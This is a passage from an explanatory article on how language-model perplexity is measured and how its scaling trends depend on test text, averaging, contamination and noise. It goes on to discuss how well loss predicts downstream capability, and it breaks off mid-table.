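A test set usually contains many documents, and the scoring program has to handle the boundaries between them consistently. It may or may not count the first token, insert a start-of-document marker, or leave the end of the previous document in the context. These choices matter most for short documents, where early tokens are a large share of the total. Mistakes in handling boundaries are easy to miss. In the OpenAI contest, an off-by-one error in handling the start marker biased the scores of documents that began near the edge of a block. According to Paudel and Sheshappanavar, participants were still correcting it in the last phase of the six-week contest.

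Formatting can also make a familiar kind of text unfamiliar to a model. The Penn Treebank test text consists of newspaper articles without capitals or punctuation, with a marker in place of every unusual word. A model trained on ordinary web pages has rarely seen this format, so its perplexity depends partly on how quickly it adapts. The Paloma benchmark sets rules for measurement choices of this kind.

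Even bits per byte depends on how a computer stores the text. Limisiewicz and colleagues doubled the length of English text by inserting bytes that carried no information. At 10²⁰ operations, the best score fell from 0.960 to 0.492 bits per byte, although the text was no easier to predict. The standard encoding has a similar effect across languages, because it uses two bytes for a Russian letter and three for a Hindi one. The best scores were 0.461 for Russian and 0.337 for Hindi. The same sentences take about 2.0 times as many bytes in Russian as in English, and 2.6 times as many in Hindi. Multiplying the scores by these ratios gives 0.92 and 0.88, close to the English score of 0.960. The encoding only rescales the curve for a single text, but in a multilingual test set it also changes how much each language counts.

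### How the average weights the text

The same measurements can produce different averages. An invented test set contains ten long code files and 90 short poems, with code making up 90 percent of the bytes. A small model scores 0.40 bits per byte on code and 1.60 on poems, and a larger model scores 0.30 and 1.50.

| Weighting | Small model | Larger model | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every byte counts equally | 0.52 | 0.42 | 19% |
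| Both sources count equally | 1.00 | 0.90 | 10% |
| Every document counts equally | 1.48 | 1.38 | 7% |

The weighting changes the slope as well as the level, because the two kinds of text improve by different proportions. If every token counts equally, a tokenizer that cuts code into short tokens gives code more weight than one that cuts it into long tokens, so the averages for two models with different tokenizers are weighted differently.

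The result also depends on whether you average before or after converting loss to perplexity. If two documents of equal length have losses of 1 and 3, the average loss is 2 and the perplexity is 7.4. Averaging their separate perplexities, 2.7 and 20.1, gives 11.4 because the harder document dominates the average.

An average can also hide how the loss is spread. *Byte Language Models* found that byte models predict many bytes almost perfectly and concentrate their losses near the start of words and similar units, while token models spread their losses more evenly. Averaging the byte losses over the stretches of text that tokens cover removed most of this difference in spread and left the mean unchanged. A median would have been much more sensitive to the choice of unit.

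Some measures leave out most of the text. LongPPL, for example, averages only the tokens whose prediction depends on distant context. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) fits a separate scaling law to LongPPL, with one term for model size and others for the amounts of short-context and long-context training. Extra long-context training could improve LongPPL considerably but hardly change the average over all tokens.

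### Test text in the training data

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect of leaked test text by adding copies of the MATH test set to the training data. The test set contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in all. They trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set, and fitted a curve with a floor for each number of copies.

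With no copies of the test set in the training data, the fitted loss floor was 3.594. A single copy brought almost every model below that floor, which, according to the curve, no amount of clean training should do. With 316 copies, the fitted floor was 0.035. Leakage also raised the exponent, making the curve steeper. The models' advantage in correct answers vanished when the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, which shows that the models had memorized the solutions without getting better at mathematics.

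The exact floor is uncertain, because each fit used only five small models. Each copy also made up a large share of the training text, about 0.2 percent for the smallest model, compared with 0.00014 percent of a trillion tokens. Even so, *Hubble* (2025), a study that includes models with 8 billion parameters, also found that memorization of test examples begins with a single copy and strengthens with more.

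Leakage can have a larger effect at scale for two reasons. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, and a larger collection of web pages is more likely to contain the test text, perhaps many times over in reposts and quotations. Extra fresh text counteracts this by diluting the copies. When the team trained heavily contaminated models for longer on new text, their loss on the test set rose. The number of copies at which extra training stopped helping fell from 32 for the 34-million-parameter model to one for the 93-million-parameter model. Whether leakage steepens a real scaling curve therefore depends on whether the copies multiply faster than the rest of the corpus.

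Old public benchmarks are especially exposed to leakage into training data. A standard baseline in *Shortformer* had a perplexity of 18.65 on WikiText-103, and two years later Chinchilla reached 7.16. The baseline was trained on the benchmark's own training articles, while Chinchilla was far larger and was trained on much of the web. The drop isn't evidence of a scaling law, because it combines the effects of scale, data and perhaps leakage.

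An implausibly good score can be a sign of leakage. Paudel and Sheshappanavar set aside 48 contest entries that scored below 0.9 bits per byte because they suspected leakage. The best verified score before the deadline was 1.058. Some of the leading verified entries adjusted their parameters on the test text during scoring, so their results aren't comparable with the loss of a fixed model.

### Text written after the training cutoff

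The most direct protection against memorization is to test on text written after the model was trained. Greene did this with news articles from 2026 and with Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, published in May 2026. On the encyclical, the score fell from 0.71 bits per byte for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to 0.61 for the 4-billion one and 0.56 for the 14-billion one, much as it did on the news. Larger models therefore do better even on text they cannot have memorized as a whole, although new documents can still quote old ones.

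Fresh text makes a trend harder to measure because it contains names and events that were not in the training data of any model of its time, which raises the loss for reasons unrelated to scale. It also stops being fresh as soon as the next model trains on it. Replacing the text each year would make results from different years hard to compare, because one year's news may be easier to predict than another's. For a fair trend, every model, including the oldest, must score the same new text, which is possible only if the developers have kept the old models.

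### Sampling error and variation between runs

Part of any difference between two losses is due to chance, including the choice of test passages. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* used 204,800 test sequences with about 840 million tokens, and estimated a sampling error of 0.00063 in the loss of a 50-million-parameter model. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of sequences, so 1,000 similar sequences would give an error of about 0.009. Much of this error cancels out when two models are tested on the same passages, but not when the passages differ, as they did in *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024). That study tested every model on about 2.6 million tokens, which covered different amounts of text depending on the tokenizer.

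The other source is the training run itself, which starts from random parameters and reads the data in a random order. When the OpenEuroLLM team trained the same small model five times, the standard deviation of the loss was 0.0027, four times the sampling error. It was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. Other estimates are higher:

- *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found a standard deviation of 0.008 for 300-million-parameter models trained on only 200 million tokens. Varying only the starting parameters or only the order of the data gave almost as much.
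- *Shortformer*'s WikiText-103 baseline had a standard deviation of 0.24 in perplexity, or about 0.013 in the loss.
- Kaplan and colleagues put the variation between runs at around 0.05 and advised averaging several runs before trusting smaller differences.

Kaplan's team thought the variation stayed about the same as models grew. In the Farseer experiments, Li and colleagues found that the scatter around their fitted curve shrank from 0.002 bits per character for small models to 0.0004 for large ones. Developers rarely repeat their largest runs, so they usually have to estimate the noise in those runs from smaller ones.

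Random noise of this kind scatters the points around a curve without moving the curve in a consistent direction. It matters more as the loss approaches its floor, because each further improvement is smaller. With the exponent from Hoffmann's compute formula, lowering the loss by 0.01 takes 7 percent more compute when the loss is 1.0 above the floor, 30 percent more when it is 0.25 above (about Chinchilla's level), and more than four times as much when it is 0.05 above. The OpenEuroLLM standard deviation of 0.0027 would correspond to 7 percent of the compute at Chinchilla's level but over 40 percent at 0.05 above the floor. More test text and repeated runs reduce this uncertainty, but they don't remove a consistent error such as a change of context window between models.

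## Does the choice of test text change the trend?

The test text changes the trend as well as the level of the loss. It has a large effect on the floor and a smaller one on the exponent. In the 2020 study, the curves for different texts ran almost parallel, but all the texts were English and came from books, Wikipedia or the web. Later studies added computer code, regional varieties of English and hundreds of narrow subjects. They found that models improve about twice as fast on some texts as on others, and that a model can get worse on a few of them as training continues.

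### Nearly parallel curves in 2020

Kaplan and colleagues trained their models only on text from web pages linked from Reddit, but also tested them on four other collections: two of books, one of Wikipedia articles and one from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. On every collection the loss fell as a power law in model size, with nearly the same exponent. They described the loss on other kinds of text as higher by a roughly constant amount, although they wrote in a chart caption that this gap grows very slowly.

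They also compared one large model, at points throughout its training, with smaller models that had finished training. Models with the same loss on the training distribution had about the same loss on the other texts, regardless of how many layers they had or whether they had finished training.

"Parallel" can mean that either the ratio or the difference between the losses on two texts stays constant. The ratio is constant if both texts have the same exponent and no floor, and the difference is constant if one text adds a constant penalty. Under the 2020 formula for model size, the loss falls from 4.0 to 2.3 as a model grows from 1 million to 1.5 billion parameters. A text whose loss is always 10 percent higher would start 0.40 above that curve and finish 0.23 above it. When the penalty is small, as it was in 2020, the two patterns are hard to tell apart.

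### An example with code and web text

The invented example below shows what happens when both the floor and the exponent differ. Let x be the multiple of some starting amount of compute, and suppose that

code loss = 0.5 + x^(−0.2)

web loss = 1.7 + x^(−0.1)

The loss on each text starts 1.0 above its floor. With 100 times the compute, the code loss falls from 1.50 to 0.90, or 40 percent, and the web loss falls from 2.70 to 2.33, or 14 percent. The larger exponent for code explains only part of this gap. With an exponent of 0.1, the code loss would still fall by 25 percent, because it starts lower and the same absolute drop is therefore a larger percentage.

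A power law without a floor makes the two texts look even less alike. Drawn through the points at x = 1 and x = 100, it has an exponent of 0.11 for code and 0.03 for web text, a ratio of 3.5 when the true ratio is 2. It also underestimates the loss at x = 10,000, predicting 0.54 for code when the true value is 0.66, and 2.01 for web text when the true value is 2.10. The error is larger for code because the code curve flattens more over this range.

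In a mixed test set, the slope again depends on the weighting:

| Share of code | Loss at x = 1 | Loss at x = 100 | Loss at x = 10,000 | Fall from 1 to 100 | Fall from 100 to 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.70 | 2.33 | 2.10 | 14% | 10% |
| 10% | 2.58 | 2.19 | 1.95 | 15% | 11% |
| 50% | 2.10 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 23% | 15% |
| 90% | 1.62 | 1.04 | 0.80 | 36% | 23% |
| 100% | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 40% | 27% |

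The excess loss on a mixture is a sum of two power laws, which is not a power law. For the half-and-half mixture, the local exponent falls from 0.15 at the start to 0.13 at x = 10,000, and continues to fall towards 0.10. This happens because the excess on code shrinks faster, so the slower-improving text makes up a growing share of the average excess. A curve with one exponent can fit the mixture well over a limited range and still predict too low a loss far beyond it.

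Changing the mixture between models distorts the trend more. Suppose a developer tests the first model on a set with 10 percent code, and a model with 100 times the compute on a set with 50 percent code. The loss falls from 2.58 to 1.61, or 37 percent. If both sets had 10 percent code, it would have fallen 15 percent.

Real texts seem to differ mostly in their floors. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained 88 models of 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters on each of six datasets, and fitted Hoffmann's formula to each dataset. StarCoder is entirely code, Proof Pile 2 is mathematical and scientific text, and the other four are mostly English prose. The last column is derived from the fitted exponents, assuming the best balance of parameters and tokens.

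| Dataset | Floor | α (parameters) | β (tokens) | Excess removed by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 43% |
| Proof Pile 2 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 42% |
| SmolLM Corpus | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 40% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 40% |
| SlimPajama | 2.01 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 40% |
| FineWeb | 2.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 39% |

The highest floor is two and a half times the lowest, but extra compute removes nearly the same share of the loss above the floor on every dataset. According to the fitted formulas, from 20 million parameters at the smallest budget to 750 million at the largest, total loss falls by 43 percent on StarCoder and 32 percent on FineWeb, while the loss above the floor falls by 76 and 71 percent.

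For these figures, each model was tested on the kind of text it had trained on, so the training text and the test text changed together. The losses are also per token, so the floors don't show which text is more predictable per character.

### Hundreds of narrow domains

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues built *Paloma* to find out whether a falling loss on one broad test set hides texts on which loss falls slowly or not at all. The benchmark has about 124 million tokens from 16 sources, divided into 546 domains. The domains include 100 Reddit forums, 100 programming languages, academic fields, Wikipedia topics, tweets in African-American and White-aligned English, and posts from fringe message boards.

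The team set five controls so that differences between models would reflect the models:

- They removed every training document that shared a paragraph with the test text. This cost at most 2.8 percent of the documents in any training set. They left code out of this step because short lines of code recur so often.
- They kept the training data in a fixed order.
- They took equally large samples from the domains within a source, aiming for at least 100,000 tokens per domain.
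- They used one tokenizer for all models, or bits per byte where that was impossible.
- They scored each document separately and split long ones into blocks that do not overlap.

They then trained six one-billion-parameter models, which differed only in their training data, on about 150 billion tokens each. For each domain, they measured how much the logarithm of the loss fell per tenfold increase in training tokens, using the results at about 20 billion and 150 billion tokens.

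The model trained on C4 got worse on 65 domains over this period. The one trained on the English part of mC4, a larger set of web pages with similar filtering, got worse on 43. The other four models got worse in only six cases in total. Among those four, the fastest-improving domain typically improved 1.9 times as fast as the slowest. Two points are too few to separate a floor from an exponent, so this ratio mixes the two effects, as the straight lines in the code and web example did.

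Gaps in the training data probably explain the worst results. The model trained on C4 had a perplexity of 391,171 on scientific papers in LaTeX, the markup language many scientists write in, but only 14 on another collection of academic papers without the markup. The first figure is equivalent to a loss of 12.9, which is worse than the loss of about 10.8 from guessing evenly across the vocabulary. The team suspected that C4's filters had removed nearly everything resembling LaTeX. They also suggested that mC4's filters against sexual terms had removed much of the text about dating and relationships.

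Adding parameters lowered the loss more reliably than more training did. Magnusson's team tested three Pythia models, the largest with 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters, and the loss fell on every domain with each increase in size. It again fell about twice as fast on the fastest-improving domain as on the slowest. The team had not trained them, so the models' training data may have included some of the test text.

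Some words get harder to predict even when the average improves. Depending on the source of the text, the Pythia model with about 7 billion parameters predicted between 8.5 and 32 percent of vocabulary entries worse than the 1-billion-parameter model did. Most of these entries were rare, but they included the word "I" in a collection where it appears 14,703 times. These worse predictions barely affect perplexity, because about 5 percent of the vocabulary accounts for half of the total loss. A test text's trend therefore mostly reflects its most common strings.

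### Gaps between subjects and varieties of English

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured whether the gap between two texts closes as compute grows. If the loss on each text follows a power law without a floor, their ratio does too:

loss on text 1 ÷ loss on text 2 = γ × C^Δ

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the exponent for text 2 minus the exponent for text 1. If text 1 starts with the higher loss, the gap narrows when Δ is negative and widens when it is positive. This form is easier to estimate than two full curves, but it leaves out the floors, so two texts with equal exponents and different floors would also produce a non-zero Δ over a limited range.

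The team trained 85 models on each of three datasets, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations per model. They first compared school and university subjects by measuring the loss on answers to questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. The gaps between subjects narrowed as the training budget grew. On the Nemotron dataset, which combines web pages with machine-written paraphrases, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 for science and mathematics and from 3.16 to about 1.61 for the humanities, which reduced the gap from 0.71 to 0.05. On a dataset of openly licensed text, the humanities loss was 29 percent higher than the science loss at the smallest budget, but every subject was within 5 percent of science at the largest. On a third dataset, of filtered web pages, the humanities loss was still 12 percent higher at the largest budget.

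Varieties of English behaved differently. Held and colleagues used the written part of the International Corpus of English, which samples about a million words of speech and writing from each country in the same way. The loss fell for every country, but the gap to American English moved in different directions:

| Country | Change in the gap for each tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
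| Singapore | almost unchanged |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

These changes are small next to the overall improvement, but they can reverse a ranking. With the filtered web pages as training data, Canadian and Sri Lankan English swapped places at about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a comparison at one scale would not have shown.

Across ten countries, the gap closed faster where more English speakers were online when researchers collected the corpus, with a correlation between 0.82 and 0.84 on all three training datasets. This fits the idea that models improve faster on a variety of English when their training data contain more of it. However, the number of speakers online is only a rough proxy for the amount of training text, and ten countries are too few to rule out other explanations.

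The shifts came from model size. When the team enlarged the model and kept the number of training tokens fixed, the gaps changed much as they did in the main experiment. When they trained a 40-million-parameter model on more text, all the countries improved together and the gaps stayed the same. Two texts may therefore show different trends as models get larger, but not as a model of fixed size trains for longer. However, the evidence on longer training comes from one very small model, and in Magnusson's experiments longer training did change the gaps between domains.

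### Predicting one loss from another

If two losses each follow a curve with a floor, one of them can be written as a function of the other. Let

L₀ = E₀ + a × x^(−p)

L₁ = E₁ + b × x^(−q)

where x is again the scale. Solving the first equation for x and putting the result into the second gives

L₁ = E₁ + K × (L₀ − E₀)^κ

where κ = q/p and K = b × a^(−κ). This is a loss-to-loss curve. Compute has dropped out, and the exponent κ is the ratio of the two original exponents. In the code and web example, κ is 2 and K is 1, so the code loss is 0.5 + (web loss − 1.7)². A web loss of 2.33 gives a code loss of 0.90, as before. The constant penalty that Kaplan's team described is the special case in which κ and K are both 1.

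Brandfonbrener and colleagues first applied this formula to pairs of models that had the same number of parameters and training tokens but different training datasets. They predicted one model's loss on text like its training data from the other model's loss on text like its own. The values of κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. From FineWeb-Edu to StarCoder, κ was 1.10, far below the value of 2 in the invented example. Even these small departures from 1 mattered, because straight lines extrapolated substantially worse. The fitted curves still predicted loss well for models with 3.3 billion parameters and about 20 times the compute of any run in the fit.

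They then tested single models on texts from the other datasets, which isolates the effect of the test text. Many of these curves were also close to straight, as in the 2020 result. The clearest exceptions came from testing models on code after they had trained on web pages with little or no code. For these models, each further drop in web loss brought a smaller drop in code loss, and the lowest code loss they were predicted to reach was well above that of a model trained on code. Loss on code can therefore fall quickly or level off early, depending on the training data.

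On other texts, the trend curves the opposite way. For correct answers to easy school science questions, κ was 0.36, so equal drops in the web loss brought larger and larger drops in the loss on the answers. Brandfonbrener's team suggests that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn.

Loss-to-loss curves also save compute. A developer who has a full set of runs on one dataset can estimate the scaling law for another from only eight new runs. These estimated laws explained at least 98.6 percent of the variation in loss across all 88 models on the new dataset, while laws fitted to the eight runs alone explained between 45 and 97.5 percent. The method depends on good estimates of the loss floors, and the team expects errors in these to be the main cause of failure when extrapolating further.

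### Training data, architecture and size

A loss-to-loss curve is useful only if it still holds when a developer changes the model. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. They changed one part of the training setup at a time and checked whether the new models fell on the old curve.

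Changing the training data moved the curve a long way. Changing the number or width of the layers, the context length (from 1,024 to about 3,000 tokens), the learning rate or its schedule had almost no effect on it. The curve moved slightly with a different tokenizer, when losses were measured in bits per byte, and with a switch from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, which processes text quite differently. Changes other than the training data can still make a model better or worse overall, but they move it along nearly the same curve.

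The table shows four of their models, each with about 420 million parameters and about 8 billion training tokens.

| Architecture | Training data | Loss on FineWeb-Edu | Loss on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.89 |
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 4.02 |
| Llama | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |
| Mamba | The Pile | 3.32 | 2.75 |

Switching architecture changes the loss by at most 0.13. Switching a Llama model's training data from FineWeb-Edu to the Pile lowers its loss on the Pile by 1.14 and raises its loss on FineWeb-Edu by 0.42. Whether a chart shows a large improvement or a decline between these two models therefore depends on the test text, even though their size and number of training tokens are the same.

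Some models released by another team did not fall on the expected curves. Mayilvahanan and colleagues noticed that these models use the same embedding table for input and output, while their own use two separate tables, but they did not test whether this was the cause. They also trained mostly small models, so their evidence that size doesn't matter is weaker for models with many billions of parameters.

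These results mean that a developer who keeps the training data fixed can convert the trend on one test text into the trend on another. If the training data change from one model to the next, no fixed conversion exists.

### A comparison that the test text reversed

The same effect can change which training dataset appears better. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on C4 and on RedPajama, a mixture that includes web pages, books, papers and code from GitHub. They plotted each model's score on a task against its perplexity on a test text, first using C4 as the test text and then Paloma's 100 programming languages.

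On CoQA, which tests answering questions in a conversation about a passage, the RedPajama models did better at a given perplexity when the test text was C4, but the C4 models did better when it was code. On HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, the two groups fell on one curve when the test text was C4, but the C4 models appeared far ahead when it was code.

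The models and their task scores were the same in both charts, and only the horizontal axis differed. The likely explanation is that RedPajama contains code and C4 has very little, so a RedPajama model has a much lower loss on code than a C4 model that is equally good at answering questions. Plotting task scores against code perplexity therefore shifts the RedPajama points towards lower perplexity, which makes the C4 models seem more capable at the same perplexity.

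This experiment shows that a developer who compares training datasets at equal perplexity can get the opposite answer by choosing a different test text. It doesn't show how fast either group's loss falls with compute, because neither axis represents scale. It also covers only two tasks, chosen as counterexamples from a collection in which 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly as loss fell.

### Why the exponent might depend on the text

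One theory derives the exponent from how often different skills are needed to predict a text. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose that predicting text requires a very large number of separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most common quantum follows a power law, proportional to k^(−(α+1)).

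Suppose a model has learned the first n quanta, and each missing one raises the loss by the same amount wherever it is needed. The excess loss is then proportional to the share of predictions that need a missing quantum:

excess ∝ (n+1)^(−(α+1)) + (n+2)^(−(α+1)) + … ≈ n^(−α) / α

If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the model's size N, and the loss falls as N^(−α). How quickly usefulness declines from one skill to the next therefore determines the scaling exponent. The curve is smooth because it averages over a huge number of small jumps.

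The theory could also explain why different texts have different exponents. The training text determines the order in which a model learns skills, but a test text may need those skills in different proportions. If the share of the test text that depends on the k-th quantum falls as k^(−(γ+1)), the same sum gives an exponent of γ on that text. The exponent is larger for text that relies mainly on common skills, so models improve faster with scale on that text than on text that draws on many rare skills.

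Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. They mixed 500 small logic puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4 and trained simple networks on the mixture. The networks learned each puzzle suddenly, at a scale that depended on how common it was, while the average loss fell smoothly at about the predicted rate. This confirms that the mechanism can produce a scaling law when the data have the right structure.

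The evidence from real language is weaker. On the Pile, the loss of six Pythia models fell with an exponent of 0.083, after the team left out the largest model because it did not fit the trend. Under the theory, the usefulness of quanta must then fall off with an exponent of 1.083. To check this, the team grouped 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well by how each would change the model's parameters in training, assuming that tokens in the same group depend on the same skill. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing number sequences. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about 1.24, which is consistent with 1.083 only because the team puts the uncertainty at 0.2 or more.

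Loss on most tokens also fell gradually over several model sizes, whereas the simplest version of the theory predicts one sudden drop. Michaud's team suggests that such tokens depend on many quanta at once, but acknowledges that learning may simply be smooth. All the language measurements come from the Pile, so they do not test whether the theory explains differences between texts.

A further prediction matches published fits poorly. If a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn each quantum, the exponent for training data should be α/(α+1), which is always smaller than α, the exponent for parameters. The 2020 parameter exponent of 0.076 gives a predicted data exponent of 0.071, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. The published Chinchilla coefficients come closer, with a prediction of 0.25 against 0.28. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues gives a prediction of 0.26 against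 0.37, and the six datasets in the earlier table give predictions of 0.30 to 0.35 against measured values of 0.42 to 0.45. The mechanism may still be partly right, because the prediction also assumes that parameters and data limit learning separately, and in practice a developer can trade one for the other.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power law in skill frequency instead of assuming it. It models a dataset as clusters that form when random links join nearby points, and the power law follows from that structure. In this model, a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel, which fits the smooth improvement in predicting most tokens better than learning skills one at a time does.

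## Does lower perplexity mean a more capable model?

For base models with the same training data and tokenizer, a lower loss usually means a higher average score on tests of what a model can do, which researchers call downstream tasks. Loss is a much poorer guide to any single test, and it leaves out what developers add after pretraining. From January 2025 to July 2026, open-weight reasoning models gained capability about half as fast at a fixed loss as the best open-weight models did overall. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, and a reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers.)

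Lower loss doesn't automatically make a model more capable, although the notes *GPT 4.5* quote OpenAI's GPT-4.5 team as saying, "Lower test loss means greater intelligence". The probability that a model gives a particular answer to a question is e^(−ℓ), where ℓ is the loss on that answer, summed over its tokens, but the pretraining loss is an average over every token of every training document. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) points out that losses vary from document to document and that a test question may resemble nothing in the training text. Two models with the same average loss could therefore do very differently on an exam.

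### Models with the same loss

Models with the same perplexity did about equally well on tests of ability, at least when their training data matched. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese, and tested copies of each saved about every 43 billion tokens during training. They also trained 28 smaller models, each from scratch, on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens. The 12 tests covered six kinds of task, each in both languages.

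Models of different sizes had the same scores at a given loss, whether they had reached it through more parameters or more training text. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on both TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and HellaSwag. Losses and scores read off the published charts for Meta's LLaMA models showed the same pattern, except that the largest model did worse than smaller ones at the same loss during the first tenth of its training.

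On four of the tests, scores rose above chance only after the loss fell to about 2.2. These were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam), GSM8K (math word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. MMLU questions have four options, so chance is 25 percent. The 28 smaller models all scored close to chance on all four.

A threshold in loss implies a threshold in size. If the loss follows L = E + (N₀/N)^α, where N₀ is a constant, it drops below a threshold η only when

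N > N₀ × (η − E)^(−1/α)

An ability can thus seem to appear suddenly in models above a certain size, even when loss falls smoothly. Researchers call such abilities emergent.

In 2023, Schaeffer and others argued that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives a model no credit for moving closer to the right answer. Du and colleagues tested this on MMLU and C-Eval with two gradual measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. The threshold still appeared with these measures. The Brier score improved earlier, but until the loss fell below the threshold, it was no better than 0.75, which is what a model scores by giving each of four options 25 percent.

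Du's result supports using loss to measure progress, but a developer whose models all had losses above 2.2 could not have predicted their later MMLU scores by extending the trend. The 2.2 threshold applies only to Du's text mixture and tokenizer, so it can't be used for anyone else's models.

### Models from different developers

In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the link between perplexity and capability holds when training data, tokenizer and architecture all differ. They tested 31 public base models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. They measured loss in bits per character on web pages, Python code from GitHub and mathematics papers, all from 2023, with roughly 100 million characters or more of each. Every model had a context of 1,900 tokens.

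The average score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of −0.93 and a typical error of 3.1 percentage points. These overall figures cover only the 19 general-purpose models, because the specialised coding and mathematics models took only the tests in their own area. Within each area, the correlation was about −0.95. Individual benchmarks also fitted well, with three in the knowledge area showing correlations between −0.88 and −0.95.

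The models ranged from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, and such a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get. A typical error of three points is small compared with the gap between the weakest and strongest models, but it is too large for ranking two models of similar strength.

The correlation also depended on the choice of text. It was much weaker when Huang's team compared mathematics scores with loss on web pages, or knowledge scores with loss on code. For MMLU, it strengthened from −0.89 to −0.93 when they replaced web pages with textbooks. For mathematics problems that a model solves by writing a program, loss on a mixture of code and mathematics papers predicted scores better than loss on either alone.

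Some models scored well above the line. DeepSeek's coding models did so on two coding benchmarks, and Huang and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had trained them on private data resembling those tests. Alibaba's Qwen models did so in mathematics. They assigned unusually high probabilities to the benchmark questions, a sign that the questions had been in their training data, and Huang and colleagues left these models out of the mathematics fit. Training on material close to a test can evidently raise the score by more than one would predict from the loss on ordinary text.

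### Averages and single tests

Gadre and colleagues, whose loss forecasts for heavily trained models came within 0.7 percent, also fitted a formula that turns loss into an error rate on downstream tasks:

error = ε − k × e^(−γL) = ε − k × perplexity^(−γ)

Here ε is the error rate that a very poor model would approach, and k and γ set how much and how quickly the error falls as the loss L falls. The team fitted this equation to six models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, and combined it with their loss formula to predict the error rate of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its compute and its ratio of tokens to parameters. This took a twentieth of the compute used to train that model. The table gives the gap between each predicted and actual error rate as a percentage of the actual rate.

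| Training data | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.1% | 29% | 15% | 17% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 14% | 8% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 17% | 2% | 82% |

The average is far easier to predict than its parts, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. The smallest errors are probably also partly due to luck. The same method was off by 3.6 percent for the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens. When the team left the largest of the six models out of the fit, the 0.05 percent error grew to 10.6 percent.

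The 17 tasks were also a favourable selection. Gadre's team started with 46 and kept those on which at least one model with 154 million parameters scored 10 points above chance. Lourie and colleagues reanalysed all 46 in 2025 and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores were too noisy to fit, followed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, or got worse as the loss fell. They also showed that changing the test text can reverse a comparison between training datasets.

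The models in this count were small, with at most 6.9 billion parameters, and on some tasks they were still near chance, where Du's results suggest a flat line. Stronger models might improve smoothly on more of the 46 tasks. The count is still a reason for developers to be cautious, because they fit their forecasts to small models.

Details of the test can also change the trend. Lourie and colleagues compared Gadre's results with those from DataDecide, a later project by Magnusson's team, on the ten tasks both had used, and three looked different. Scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in Gadre's results but improved steadily in Magnusson's, where each question had more answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed an upward trend in Gadre's models and none in Magnusson's, whose losses covered too narrow a range to reveal one. MMLU scores rose in both, but the curves differed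 in shape and noise.

The evidence for a tight link between perplexity and capability is dated. Du, Huang and Gadre all published in early 2024, and they studied base models that gave short answers, on tests that the best current models have largely mastered. HellaSwag was already becoming less useful then, because the models in Huang's study averaged more than 80 percent on it, which left little room to tell them apart.

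### How wrong answers weaken the link

A multiple-choice score depends on more than the probability of the right answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, broke the calculation of the score into steps to find where the connection with scale weakens:

1. The model's loss on the correct answer gives the probability of that answer among everything the model could have written.
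2. Dividing by the total probability of all the listed options gives the correct answer's share.
3. The model gets the question right if the correct answer has the largest share, and wrong otherwise.

The invented example below follows one question with four options through three models of increasing size.

| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
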